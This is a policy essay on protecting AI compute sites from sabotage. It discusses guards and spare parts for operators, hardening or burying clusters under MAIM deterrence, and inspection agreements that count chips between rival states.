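An American operator worried about intruders and angry employees should start with the cheap measures: guards, a wide fence, background checks, limits on who can enter alone, and spare parts stored away from the equipment they would replace. Dispersal is a poor response to this threat because each new site needs its own guards and technicians. The operator can't hide a large site, but it can ask officials to leave detailed drawings of its power equipment out of public permit files.

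Physically protecting a site costs the operator little, but repairs take longer when technicians need escorts, and staff lose some privacy. Fences don't protect people away from the site, such as the Indianapolis councillor whose house someone shot at, so the operator's planning with the police should cover local officials and employees' homes.

Simultaneous attacks on several sites would change the choice, because they would suggest an organised group or a foreign state. A company that keeps one spare transformer for five sites is well prepared for a lone saboteur, but not for attackers who destroy three in one night.

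### A state that fears a rival's strike

A government in this position should start with measures that speed recovery, such as checkpoints in several cities, spare electrical equipment and software that lets training continue after a site is lost. These measures reduce what an attacker can gain, cost little compared with a new campus and also help after accidents. They are unlikely to provoke an attack, because few rivals would start a war over a stock of electrical transformers and most developers already keep checkpoints. A strict supporter of MAIM would still object that they weaken the threat of sabotage.

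Deep burial and secret sites are harder to justify, because they are slow and expensive to build and give the rival a reason to strike early. They make sense only for a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does and can start building long before the danger peaks. Openness is risky too, because a state that admits inspectors and tolerates spying may have its models stolen, and the rival may be cheating.

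The government should therefore ask for talks and pay for research into verification before it starts burying sites. IAPS counts that research among the few policies that make sense for both supporters and opponents of MAIM. If the rival refused inspection and began to bury its own clusters, the case for hardening would be much stronger. If training came to need far fewer chips, neither side could rely on strikes to stop the other, and burying large sites would lose much of its purpose.

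### Two states with an inspection agreement

Once two states agree to inspections, large declared sites suit them better than many small ones. Inspectors can count the chips and watch the gates, and declaring the sites reveals little because their addresses are mostly public already. MIRI's proposed limits on chips and compute would fit such an agreement, because counting chips is much easier than judging whether AI systems are doing the research.

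The states would give up secret sites, most mobile ones and some of the safety that dispersal provides. They could still allow guards, spare parts and drone defences, which both states need against third parties. A written list of permitted defences would serve the same purpose as the limits in the 1972 treaty, and would prevent a dispute over each new construction project.

Governments could also promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement for their nuclear facilities in 1988 and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after fighting a war in 1999. Supporters of MAIM would want an exception for a state that broke the limits, but each government would then have to trust the other not to invent a violation. A promise that lapses only after inspectors report a serious breach would be safer.

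The two governments would need to revise the agreement if many chips turned out to be missing from the register, if a register leaked, or if a 10 MW site became large enough to train a model the agreement forbids. In that last case, counting chips at the largest campuses would no longer be enough, and the governments would have to inspect many more ordinary buildings or accept a greater risk of cheating.
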